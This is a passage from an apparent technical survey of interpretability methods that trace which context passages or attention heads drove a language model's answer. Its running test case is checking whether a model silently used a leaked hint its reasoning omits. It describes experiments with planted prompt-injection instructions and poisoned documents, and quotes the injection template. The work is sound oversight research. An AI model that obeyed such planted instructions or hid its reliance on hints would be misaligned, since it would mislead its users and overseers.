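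The definition also covers only where a head's largest weight falls, not how the head changes the token's score. The two GPT-2 heads that lowered the score of "Google" attended mainly to "Google", so whenever the model wrote "Google" anyway, they would have counted as copying it. Switching off 50 heads together shows that the group helps the model retrieve text, but some of those heads could still hinder retrieval.

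### Retrieval without copying

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, object that a copying test misses heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it. They also cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which heads chosen for copying transferred poorly from one domain to another. Their own score ignores the answer. It adds up the attention that a head gives to a relevant document $d$ from each token of the question $q$, and averages over the question:

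$$\text{QRscore}_h = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in d} a_{ij}$$

Finding heads by this score took only 70 examples from a benchmark of questions about long conversations. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the top 32 of these heads almost completely destroyed performance on the needle test. Switching off the top 32 copying heads did much less damage, even though they had been identified using the needle test. Only 8 heads were on both lists.

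The query-focused heads were also better at finding relevant passages. On the same benchmark, ranking passages by the attention of 16 such heads recovered 85.6 percent of the relevant ones, compared with 81.5 percent for copying heads and 73.2 percent for all heads together. Before ranking, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the attention each passage received when the question was just "N/A". This removes the attention a passage would get regardless of the question. Tu and colleagues made no such correction to their attention shares. But a passage can be relevant without the model using it. In the chemistry prompt, these heads might well attend from the question to the note even if the model answered from the chemistry alone.

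Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, went further and measured what each head writes. Their method, LOCOS, takes the vector that a head moves from position $j$ to the current position $i$ and calculates how much it directly adds to the score of the correct answer $y$:

$$\phi_j = a_{ij}\, u_y \cdot (W_O v_j)$$

Here $W_O$ is the head's output matrix and $u_y$ is the vector the model uses to convert the residual stream into a score for $y$. In the paper's illustration, two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the right answer is the name "Yuki". One has an attention weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the score of "Yuki", while the other has a weight of 0.08 and adds 1.3. LOCOS sums $\phi$ over the needle, subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of other text, and averages the result over many prompts.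 A head that attends to the needle but lowers the answer's score therefore gets a low LOCOS score, whereas the copying test could rank it high.

The test of LOCOS used NoLiMa, a version of the needle test whose questions require understanding the needle instead of matching its words. Qwen3-8B normally scored 0.401 for overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Disabling 50 LOCOS heads reduced the score to zero, while disabling 50 copying heads reduced it to 0.292. Performance on simple arithmetic and factual questions that needed no retrieval hardly changed.

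To test how much of this came from looking at what heads write, Gema, Alex and Minervini put plain attention weights into the same formula. In Qwen3-8B, removing the heads chosen this way lowered the score to 0.148, which is most of the drop seen with LOCOS. LOCOS did clearly better in three of six models and about the same in two, while in Gemma-3-27B the attention-only version found the more important heads. Attention weights can therefore identify heads that matter if one compares the needle with the rest of the text, though less reliably than LOCOS.

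Disabling heads chosen for raising the right answer's score could lower that score even if the heads retrieve nothing. To rule this out, the researchers disabled the heads with the most negative LOCOS scores, and performance barely changed. They describe these as heads that support the right answer from text outside the needle. However, the control is weaker than it looks, because a head also gets a negative score if it attends to the needle and lowers the right answer's score, and disabling such a head should not hurt performance.

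LOCOS also measures only direct transfer from the needle to the answer. If one head moves the needle's content to an intermediate token and another moves it from there to the answer, LOCOS doesn't count either head as moving it from the needle to the answer.

### Different tests find different heads

An investigator who wants to check "the retrieval heads" has to choose a definition, and different definitions can select different heads. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compared two attention-based scores for the heads of an OLMo model and found a rank correlation of only 0.54. Even LOCOS and a direct test of each head's causal effect agreed on just 2 of the top 10 heads in Qwen3-8B. Gema, Alex and Minervini therefore treat their heads as important as a group, not individually.

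The active heads also change as the model writes. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied Wu and colleagues' copying condition separately to each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads met it at any one token, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads met it at least once. After the model produced each token, they switched off the heads that had copied it and generated the token again. As they raised the number of heads switched off to 20, accuracy on the needle test fell from 100 percent to zero. Other heads, including several from the fixed list of top 20, began copying in their place, but this self-repair wasn't enough to preserve accuracy.

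Part of that damage comes from choosing the heads after seeing which token the model would write, an advantage that no fixed list has. Still, a fixed list can miss heads that were active when the model wrote "B".

Self-repair may be stronger in some models than in others. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) trained models to prefer their normal answers to the ones they gave with retrieval heads switched off. On prompts of 128,000 tokens, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's average benchmark score by 2.28 points but Qwen3-8B's by only 0.89. They attribute the smaller gain to Qwen3 spreading retrieval over more heads, so that the remaining heads make up for the missing ones. They also suspect that needle tests identify heads less accurately in models that reason before answering, because the tests assume an immediate answer. If so, the tests are less useful for investigating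 whether such a model relied on a note that its written reasoning leaves out.

### Learning how much each head should count

Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid choosing a list of heads. Their method, AT2, gives every head a coefficient and learns the coefficients from removal tests.

Take a response $Y$ and a piece of the prompt $s$. For each head $h$, AT2 adds up the attention weights on the tokens of $s$ and averages this over the tokens of the response. The result, $A_h(s)$, is one number per head. The score of $s$ is a weighted sum of these numbers:

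$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h A_h(s), \qquad A_h(s) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{i \in Y} \sum_{j \in s} a^{h}_{ij}$$

Suppose a model has two attention heads. The first gives the note a weight of 0.30 and the question 0.10, while the second gives the note 0.02 and the question 0.60. A plain average gives the note 0.16 and the question 0.35. If AT2 has learned a coefficient of 5 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, the note scores 1.50 and the question 0.56, so the note now ranks above the question.

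To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and ran each one 32 times with a random half of the tokens removed. They removed a token by blocking all attention to it, in every layer and head. For each run, they added up the scores of the remaining tokens and compared the total with the log-odds of the original response. They started from equal coefficients, which is the same as plain averaging, and adjusted them to maximize the correlation between the totals and the log-odds. This took about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new response afterward requires no removals.

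AT2 was tested on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with news summaries and three sets of questions about documents. By both the top-k drop and the LDS, it did about as well as a ContextCite-style model fitted separately to each response using many removals. It also beat gradients and plain averaging of attention. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, so what AT2 learned about the models' attention heads applied across those tasks.

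Plain averaging was especially poor on Phi. In one example, Phi was given a report of an American football game and asked for Neil Rackers's shortest field goal. It answered 21 yards and listed all three of his kicks. AT2 gave high scores to tokens about those kicks, while the plain average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2's largest coefficients for Phi were concentrated in the middle layers, whereas for Llama they were spread more evenly. This may be why weighting all heads equally hurts more on Phi.

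AT2 scores a response in less than half the time of a single model run, while removal methods of similar quality need at least 32 runs. But training AT2 takes as much computation as 32 removals for each of 2,000 responses, so it saves computation only for someone with thousands of responses to check. An examiner with one suspicious answer and one suspicious note is better off removing the note.

The third model was a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored how much the model's written reasoning and any documents in the prompt influenced its final response. AT2 again matched the removal methods. This setup keeps the reasoning fixed, so an investigator would also have to score the note's influence on each sentence of the reasoning.

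AT2 has other limits, some of which Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out. It adds up separate contributions, so it can't represent two passages that matter only in combination. Attention also reflects all the tokens the model was likely to write, not just the one it wrote. If the model gave token B a probability of 0.5 and token C a probability of 0.4, it probably attended to text that supported each. Each head also has only one coefficient, so a head that copies from notes in some prompts and suppresses them in others gets a compromise between the two.

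*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar method to regions of an image. It learns only from runs in which the model answered correctly. If someone trained a score for hints this way, the training data would contain no wrong answers caused by wrong hints.

### AttnTrace and repeated passages

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses no learned coefficients. It averages over all heads, as the simplest methods do, but differs from them in two ways.

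AttnTrace first deals with noise within each passage by averaging attention over only the five tokens that receive the most. Attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, which the researchers suspect the model uses to gather information from the sentence.

The other change deals with repeated text, which splits attention among its copies. Suppose a token in the note contributes 9 to the softmax denominator and all other tokens together contribute 1. The token then gets a weight of 0.9. If the prompt contains five copies of it, each gets 9/46, or about 0.20. AttnTrace therefore scores a random 40 percent of the passages at a time, so that fewer copies share the attention, and averages the scores over 30 draws.

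To test the method, the researchers planted text that made Llama-3.1-8B give a chosen wrong answer, then had each method pick the five passages most responsible for that answer. In one experiment, they inserted an instruction five times into long documents from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. In another, they added five false documents to a large collection for each HotpotQA question, then gave the model the 50 documents that a search of the collection returned. Precision is the share of picked passages that contained planted text.

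| Method | Precision, planted instructions | Precision, false documents | Seconds per answer, false documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| Plain averaging | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

On the false documents, AttnTrace also had a recall of 0.95, meaning that it found 95 percent of them, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM.

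Attention has an advantage over leave-one-out when passages in the context are repeated. Leave-one-out fails in this case, but the attention weights of the repeated passages shrink without vanishing, and even plain averaging of the weights finds most of them. The weights therefore contain information about the original run that removing single passages doesn't recover.

AT2 did better than plain averaging on planted instructions but worse on false documents, and this held on the other datasets of each kind. Wang and colleagues blame repetition and suggest that the heads AT2 learned to favour may not be the ones that matter in other tasks. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because it affects plain averaging too. Passage length is another possible cause. AT2 adds up the attention on all of a passage's tokens, which favours long passages, whereas plain averaging divides by the number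 of tokens. The passages in the planted-instruction experiments were all 100 words long, but documents returned by a search can vary in length.

### Planted instructions and quiet hints

The instructions in these experiments followed the template "When the query is [query], output [incorrect answer]", which makes them a very easy target for attention scores. The text appears five times. It repeats the user's question, so heads that match the question to the prompt will attend to it. It also contains the exact words of the answer, so copying heads will attend to it as the model writes those words.

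A stray line that gives the answer as B has only one token that matters, and the same letter appears in the list of options. Other hints don't contain the answer. In Duzan and Cooper Stickland's experiments, a casual detail about an airline changed which airline the model chose. No attention head could copy the airline's name from that detail, because the name wasn't in it, and the detail's effect might be spread thinly over several sentences of reasoning.

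In a variant with three planted copies of the instruction, the model gave the chosen wrong answer 77 percent of the time, compared with never when there was no instruction. Removing the five passages that AttnTrace had picked reduced this to 1 percent, so the model depended on the planted text almost every time it gave that answer. These experiments don't include the much harder case of a leaked answer that is correct, on a question the model can solve.

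AttnTrace also returns five passages for any prompt, even when no passage influenced the answer. Its precision and recall were measured on prompts that contained planted text, so they don't show how often it would rank an ignored note first. A first-place ranking means that the note received more attention than the other passages, which may all have received very little.

### A forecast of the removal test

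AT2 learned its coefficients by predicting the effects of removals, so its score for the note is a forecast of what deleting the note would do. Once someone has deleted the note and seen whether the answer changes, the score adds little evidence.

Attention scores and removal tests can disagree. Suppose AT2 gives the note a high score, but the model still answers B without it. This could easily happen if the model knows the chemistry, because AT2 calculates its score from the original run, and the attention weights in that run may be the same whether or not the model needed the note. AT2 learned from removal tests, and by that standard the high score is a mistake. But the score might be right for a company that wants to know whether a model used a forbidden file, since heads may have copied the answer from the file while the model's own knowledge went unused. Or the heads may have attended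 to the file and contributed nothing. Removal has no effect in either case, so AT2's training could not teach it to distinguish the two.

Repeating a fact in the context also weakens the training signal. If a training example states a fact in two places and AT2's training removes each with probability one half, both disappear in only a quarter of the runs. If the fact appears in five places, all five disappear in only one run in 32. If the model can state the fact without the context, removing every copy may have no effect. AT2 can still learn large coefficients for the heads that retrieve such facts, but only from other examples in which those heads serve the same function.

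Trinh and colleagues tried a labelling rule based on the leave-one-out scores of a question's six context segments. They set negative scores to zero and divided each score by the total. If a segment's share was at least one sixth, they labelled it as supporting the answer from the context. Otherwise, they labelled its information as knowledge in the weights. This rule mislabels a segment that the model copied from but did not need. Perfectly predicted leave-one-out scores would lead to the same error.

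This criticism applies less to retrieval heads and AttnTrace, since neither is trained on the results of removing passages, but the evidence for them comes from similar cases. Wu and colleagues checked that their models couldn't answer the needle questions from memory, and Wang and colleagues used wrong answers that the model rarely gave by itself. Both studies showed that attention can find a passage the model needed, but they didn't test passages that the model used and could have answered without.

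### What a test on known hints would add

None of these studies tested its scores on hints that a model followed without mentioning them. Some of the data for such a test already exist. Macar and colleagues ran questions repeatedly with and without a professor's hint, which showed how much each hint raised the probability of the answer it favoured. Someone could calculate AT2 and AttnTrace scores for the hint in each run and check whether they were higher on questions where the hint had more effect.

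To measure false alarms, the test would need runs in which the hint had no effect. These could include questions where the model chose the hinted option equally often with and without the hint, and prompts with an unrelated note of the same length in the same place. The test should also report results separately for hints from users, data tags and grading code, because a score that detects an explicit answer in a tag may miss an opinion. It should compare runs that mention the hint with runs that don't. A model writing about the professor's opinion will attend to that text, so a score could do well overall but fail on the runs that matter, where the model doesn't mention the hint.

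A score that passed would provide evidence about an individual run, which repeated sampling can't. The probability of necessity for the examiner's silent answer B could have been anywhere from 0.33 to 1. A score that reliably separated silent runs on questions where the hint mattered from those on questions where it didn't would help narrow that range. But it would be evidence only of dependence, because reruns with and without the hint can't identify runs in which the model used the hint but would have given the same answer anyway. To identify those runs, researchers have to intervene on the routes by which the hint's content could have reached the answer.

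## Blocking and patching the paths out of the passage

Unlike deletion, an intervention inside the network leaves the chemistry prompt unchanged and alters what certain positions can read from the note, or what they receive when they read it. Researchers may then be able to separate use from dependence, because they can disturb the note's contribution while keeping much of the original computation. To keep them short, the examples assume that the model answers with a letter and writes no reasoning.

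### Attention knockout

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, wanted to know how a model given "Beats Music is owned by" arrives at "Apple". They used attention knockout, which stops one position from reading another. Before the softmax, the researcher sets a head's score for one token to minus infinity. Its exponential is then zero, and the token gets no weight:

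$$s_{ij} = -\infty \;\Rightarrow\; a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}} = 0$$

When attention to the note is blocked, the head's other weights grow so that they still sum to 1. If a head gave 0.2 to the note, 0.3 to the question and 0.5 to the options, blocking the note leaves 0.375 for the question and 0.625 for the options. So besides removing the note, a knockout increases what the head takes in from everything else.

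Geva and colleagues blocked attention in all heads at once within a window of neighbouring layers, then moved the window through the network. They used about 1,200 facts for each of two models, a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. Blocking attention from the final position to the name ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered the probability by 35 to 45 percent. Information about which fact was needed apparently reached the final position before the answer arrived from the name, an order that deleting words from the prompt could not have revealed.

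For the chemistry prompt, suppose an investigator gets these results:

| Condition | Probability of B | Share of the note's effect lost |
|---|---|---|
| Note present, nothing blocked | 0.90 | 0% |
| Final position can't read the note | 0.75 | 21% |
| No later position can read the note | 0.25 | 93% |
| Note deleted | 0.20 | 100% |

The note raises the probability of B by 0.70. Blocking attention to the note from the final position removes 0.15 of that, or 21 percent. Blocking it from every position after the note removes 0.65, or 93 percent. Most of the effect therefore reaches the final position indirectly, through the tokens between it and the note.

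When no later position can read the note, its content cannot reach the answer, so the remaining 0.05 must have another cause. One possibility is that the note still takes up space, so the question is further from the text above the note than it would be if the note were deleted. Blocking all later positions from reading the note is a removal test, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed tokens this way when they trained AT2. It provides evidence about whether the answer depends on the note, but only the partial block provides evidence about the routes its content takes.

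The 21 percent measures how much of the effect is lost when the direct route is blocked, not how much that route can supply alone. Suppose the investigator lets only the final position attend to the note, blocking every other position, and the probability of B is 0.70. The direct route alone then supplies 0.50 of the note's 0.70 effect, or 71 percent. Both percentages can be right if the direct route and the relays carry the same letter, because blocking one copy has little effect while the other gets through. The percentages also depend on the scale. In log-odds, blocking the direct route removes 31 percent of the effect instead of 21.

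### Relays that a block leaves open

An experiment in *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) shows how a null result can arise. The researchers studied models that answer questions about images, and varied whether the question came before or after the image in the prompt. On 250 yes/no items, they blocked the final position in all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B from attending to the question, the image, or a random stretch of text of the same size.

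When the question came last, blocking the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and blocking the image had no effect. The questions were about the image, so any information the model used from it presumably arrived through the question's tokens, which came after the image and could attend to it. When the question came first, blocking the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points and blocking the question had no effect. The image tokens had already attended to the question, which measurably shifted their internal states. Random blocks changed accuracy by less than a point in both orders. As Abhinandan and colleagues say, their knockout isolates what the final position reads directly, and the blocked content can still arrive through the tokens in between. The effects are also small because the model's accuracy was below 60 percent before any block.

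An investigator can search for relays by blocking every route and then reopening them one at a time. Liang and Pan did this in their three-layer arithmetic model, where blocking the final position from all six wordless thought positions and the markers around them had cut accuracy to 3.8 percent. Reopening any one of the first four thought positions restored most of the accuracy, but reopening only the opening or closing marker did not. Someone who had blocked just one of those four positions would therefore probably have seen little change and ruled it out as a relay. If the letter from the note sits both at option B's line and at the end of the question, blocking only one of those places would mislead in the same way.

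### Activation patching

A knockout only removes information, while activation patching replaces it with information from another run. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt, the donor, and saves the internal state at some position and layer. The researcher then runs the model on the original prompt, overwrites the state at the same position and layer with the saved one, and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the answer moves towards the donor's answer, the saved state carried information that affects the answer.

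Suppose the donor is the chemistry prompt with only the note's letter changed, from B to C. Every difference between the two runs then comes from that letter. This deals with the boulder problem, in which the note affects a state and the state affects the answer, but the note makes no difference to the answer. Swapping the state at option B's line between the runs changes only what the letter changed there, so if the answer shifts, the letter affected the answer through that line.

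Patching and knockout can point to different positions. Liang and Pan changed an early number in the arithmetic problem, which made the model's answer wrong, then copied in states from a run with the correct number. Copying the state at the opening marker after the second layer brought accuracy back to 100 percent, even though the marker had been useless in the knockouts when it was the only source the final position could attend to. Probably the thought positions attend to the marker and the final position attends to the thought positions, so correcting the marker also corrects everything computed from it. The third and fourth thought positions were each enough as the only open source in the knockouts, but correcting one of them did not restore any accuracy, probably because the earlier positions still held the wrong value.

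Overwriting a state replaces everything at that position and affects everything downstream of it. This shows that the position matters, but not which head put the content there or which head moved it elsewhere.

### Path patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to test a single connection between two parts of a network. They studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their donor prompts had three unrelated names in place of Mary, John and John. They chose a *sender*, which is one attention head, and a *receiver*, which is the input to some later head or the final state from which the model computes its scores. The procedure takes four runs:

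1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the donor, and save what every head writes.
2. Run the original prompt again with every head frozen at its saved original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the donor run. Save the input that reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt a last time with nothing frozen, but give the receiver the input saved in step 2. Measure how the scores change.

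The frozen heads can't pass the change along, so any change that reaches the receiver in step 2 came from the sender without going through another head. But Wang and colleagues let the feed-forward networks and normalization steps recompute, so a "direct" path in their sense can still run through those.

Working backwards from the answer, Wang and colleagues found heads that copy "Mary" to the final position. They then found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affect the answer only by sending the copying heads information about the repeated name, which makes them attend less to it. To identify that information, they patched the four heads with outputs from specially built donors. Normally, the score of "Mary" exceeded that of "John" by 3.55 on average. The difference fell to −0.99 with donors that reversed the position information, but only to 2.45 with donors that kept the position and changed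 the name. This suggests that the four heads mostly sent information about where the repeated name was in the sentence.

A leaked letter might also work this way. A head that reads "B" in the note could direct later heads to the second option without writing the letter B. LOCOS, or any other search for heads that directly raise B's score, would miss this head. Path patching can find it if the investigator includes later heads' queries among the receivers.

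Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from one connection to any set of paths. They start with a claim that certain paths carry a behaviour, keep those paths on the original input, and feed the donor input to all the others. If the claim is right, the output shouldn't change. Their measure of success is

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change when only the other paths switch}}{\text{average change when every path switches}}$$

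They tried it on a two-layer network's tendency to repeat phrases it has already seen, using an existing explanation based on two heads working together. That explanation accounted for 28.2 percent of the behavior, and adding more paths raised the figure to 48.6 percent. Even with those paths, the explanation left out more than half of the behavior of a small network, so a short list of heads in a large model will probably leave out a good deal too.

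### A patching test for the note

The note names B in the original prompt and C in the donor. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens so that positions line up. The senders are the heads that read the note at any later position, not just the last. The investigator should choose them on separate questions, for example by finding the heads whose knockout matters, so that the choice doesn't depend on the run under investigation.

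The investigator then replaces what these heads take from the note with what they would take from a note that says C. Keeping the original run's attention weights and swapping only the value vectors at the note is safest, because a note that contradicts the chemistry may draw a different amount of attention. Everything outside the path under test stays frozen. If that path runs through option B's line, the heads that carry content from there to the final position must be left unfrozen so that the change can reach it.

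The investigator measures how much the scores of B and C change, whether or not the answer does. In the earlier example, the chemistry adds 4 to B's score and the note adds another 4, so B leads C by 8. If the chosen heads carry the note's whole contribution, the swap takes 4 from B and gives 4 to C, and the lead falls to zero. If they carry half, B ends at 6 and C at 2. The model still answers B, but the investigator can see from the smaller lead that the note was contributing. If the heads carry none of the note's contribution, the lead stays at 8.

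This can work where deletion fails, as when the model took B from the note but would have worked through the chemistry without it. With the rest of the network frozen, the patched model can't work through the chemistry instead, so the swap moves it towards C. For a strict test, the investigator should also freeze the feed-forward networks off the path, since they could otherwise supply some of the missing knowledge. If the investigator unfreezes everything, the experiment becomes a test of dependence again, because the network may then reach the answer another way.

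A fall in B's score and a rise in C's would be good evidence that the model used the note, if the following results also hold. Putting B's content into a run with the C note should raise B's score and lower C's. A donor with the same letter in different words should change little, as should swaps in heads that read an unrelated line. The effect should appear on questions the model can answer without the note, because deletion can't show that the model used the note on those questions.

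A null result is much weaker evidence, since the investigator may have picked the wrong heads. The measure from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gives the share of the note's effect that the chosen heads account for. Suppose that changing the note for every component that reads it lowers B's lead from 8 to 0, and that changing it for all of them except the chosen heads lowers the lead to 6. The chosen heads then account for 1 − 2/8, or 75 percent, of the effect. If they account for only 10 percent, a null result for them is only weak evidence about whether the model relied on the note. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take the size of the change on each prompt before averaging, because rises on some prompts could otherwise cancel falls on others.

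### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, avoid the donor prompt altogether. They record one ordinary run and trace it backwards from the final position. The state at any point is a sum of vectors, made up of what was there before, what the feed-forward network added, and what each head brought from each token. They rate each vector $z_j$ by how close it is to the sum $y$:

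$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0\right)$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A vector's importance is its proximity divided by the sum of all the proximities. The method discards connections whose importance is below a threshold and repeats the step from every remaining state until it reaches the bottom of the network.

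Suppose the state at the final position is (4, 1), where the first number is the evidence for B. A head reading the note contributed (3, 0), the earlier state contributed (2, 1), and a head that suppresses B contributed (−1, 0). The sum has length 5. The vectors from the note and the earlier state are each 2 away from the sum, so each has a proximity of 3. The suppressing head's vector is 6 away, so its proximity is 0. The importances are therefore 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the method drops the suppressing head even though it lowered B's score.

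On the Mary and John task, Ferrando and Voita's method took 5 seconds, while an automated search by patching took 8 minutes. Their routes contained most of the heads that Wang and colleagues had found, but also heads that are active on almost any text. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, used both methods because routes need no matched pair of prompts but tend to pick up generic parts and produce larger circuits.

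A route from the note to the answer shows that the note's tokens contributed a good part of what arrived. It doesn't show that this part favoured B, because the method measures how close a contribution is to the whole state, not whether it supports a particular answer. The route is also only an observation, since finding it involves no intervention, but observations like this can still be informative. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) builds a related graph from a single run, and its scores for connections between parts of the network predicted the effects of removing them with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers of the Pythia models. The paper also notes that contribution and causal effect can diverge.

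Ferrando and Voita also object that patching results depend on the donor. In their example, the model has to complete "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. An earlier study had used donors in which the starting year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita found the same heads in the routes on such prompts as on the original ones, presumably because the model still has to avoid 00. The heads became less important when the starting year ended in 00. They conclude that patching is fragile because a person has to choose the donor.

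Patching results do depend on the donor, but the comparison doesn't show that patching gave a wrong answer, because it measures which heads were active. A head can be equally active on two prompts and carry different content on each, which patching would detect. The same heads will probably read the chemistry note whether it names B or C, so comparing the routes for the two versions would show no difference, while a swap might change the answer. The donor determines what patching tests, so researchers have to report which one they used. A donor note naming C tests whether the letter matters, and a blank line of the same length tests whether the presence of any answer matters.

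### Replacement values and layer windows

Researchers who want to switch off a head rather than swap its content must still replace its output with something. The simplest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, and suggested that later parts of the network rely on the head's usual average output. They instead used the head's average output over prompts with three unrelated names, which keeps the information that the head carries a name but removes which name it is. Resampling, the other common choice, uses the head's output on a randomly chosen prompt.

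Knockouts involve a similar choice about layers. Blocking a single layer often does nothing, because neighbouring layers can read the same information. When Geva and colleagues stopped GPT-2's final position from reading the words other than the name, one layer at a time, the probability of the answer hardly changed, but blocking a window of nine layers had a large effect. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) also blocks several layers together, to stop information getting through other layers. But wider windows disrupt the model more in every way. Geva and colleagues expected them to cause bigger drops, since a model that can't read much of its prompt can't process it properly. An investigator should therefore report several window sizes and compare each with a block on unrelated text.

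Blocking the first token substantially lowers the probability of the answer whatever the token is, as one would expect if it serves as an attention sink. When Geva and colleagues left that token unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the name shrank from 60 to 40 percent. If the chemistry note is the first line of the prompt, a knockout that includes its first token would exaggerate how much the model relied on the note.

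### Self-repair

After finding the heads that copy "Mary", Wang and colleagues switched them all off at once, expecting the model to fail. The lead of "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5 percent, because other heads that had contributed little before now did most of the copying. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favors networks with backup parts.

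In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its support for the original answer. Some feed-forward networks that normally lower the score of the leading answer also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding from a small effect that a part is unimportant.

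Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary training text. Repair was common in later layers but incomplete, and it varied a great deal from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so that the right token scored higher with the head gone. They thought perhaps 30 percent of the repair came from normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's raw score, the rest of the network adds 5, and the model divides the total by 1.2, giving a final score of 5. If removing the head also shrinks the stream so that the model divides by 1.0, the final score is still 5, even though no other part of the network changed its output. Replacing a head's output with zeros can change the stream's size a lot, which is another reason to avoid that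 method.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted, and that most of it isn't repair. On their account, some later parts of the network always oppose an earlier part, in proportion to its signal. Removing the signal also removes the opposition, which looks as if other parts had compensated for the loss.

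To test this they varied the signal in steps. They used pairs of statements that were alike except that one was true and the other false, and four models that judged them. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues placed these neurons' activation on a scale $\lambda$, where +1 is the value on the actual statement, −1 is the value on its partner, and 0 is halfway between. The contribution of a later unit $r$ to the verdict then followed a straight line:

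$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A unit with a slope $\gamma_r$ of −2 and no contribution of its own would subtract 2 from the verdict in the normal run, add nothing at the midpoint, and add 2 when the signal is reversed. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the results at settings in between. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads on the Mary and John task fitted the account.

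The scale also shows a problem with the usual replacement values. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 when the note says B and 6 when it says C. The midpoint is 8, and each unit of $\lambda$ is worth 2. Setting the neuron to zero corresponds to $\lambda = -4$, far beyond anything either note would produce. Replacing it with an average of 8.5 over other prompts corresponds to $\lambda = 0.25$. These replacements look like two versions of the same test, but they set $\lambda$ to very different values. Ahmad and colleagues treat the response as linear only between −1 and +1, because it levels off beyond that. Resampling from the C note gives exactly −1, which is a good reason to use matched donors.

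Their evidence comes from short true-or-false statements, and they chose later units whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so it doesn't show how much self-repair works this way in general. The dispute still affects how to interpret a knockout of the note. Suppose heads carry 4 points of B's score from the note to the answer, and blocking them lowers the score by only 1.2 because later parts make up 70 percent of the loss. If those later parts became active only after the block, the 1.2 understates what the note did in the original run. If they were subtracting 2.8 points all along, the note's net contribution was 1.2, and the knockout measured it correctly. The heads carried the note's content in either case, so someone enforcing a ban on a document would reach the same verdict. If the knockout had produced no change at all, it would not settle whether the heads carried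 that content.

### Interventions that change how the model reads

The network can also respond to an intervention by attending elsewhere. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in written steps, then altered a number in one step. For example, if they changed "511 + 30 =" to "611 + 30 =", a model relying on the altered number should continue with 641. At the step they examined most closely, GPT-OSS-20B wrote the sum that matched the altered number only 21.1 percent of the time. In most of the other cases, it wrote the original sum, which would be 541 in this example.

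They then repeated the test with the attention weights frozen to a pattern recorded on other, unaltered problems, and the model followed the altered number 73.3 percent of the time. To check that freezing wasn't the cause, they also froze attention to patterns from altered problems, and the rate was 14.7 percent. The model evidently shifts its attention when a number doesn't fit. Changing the internal state in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the altered sum, while changing it in earlier or later layers mostly left the original one.

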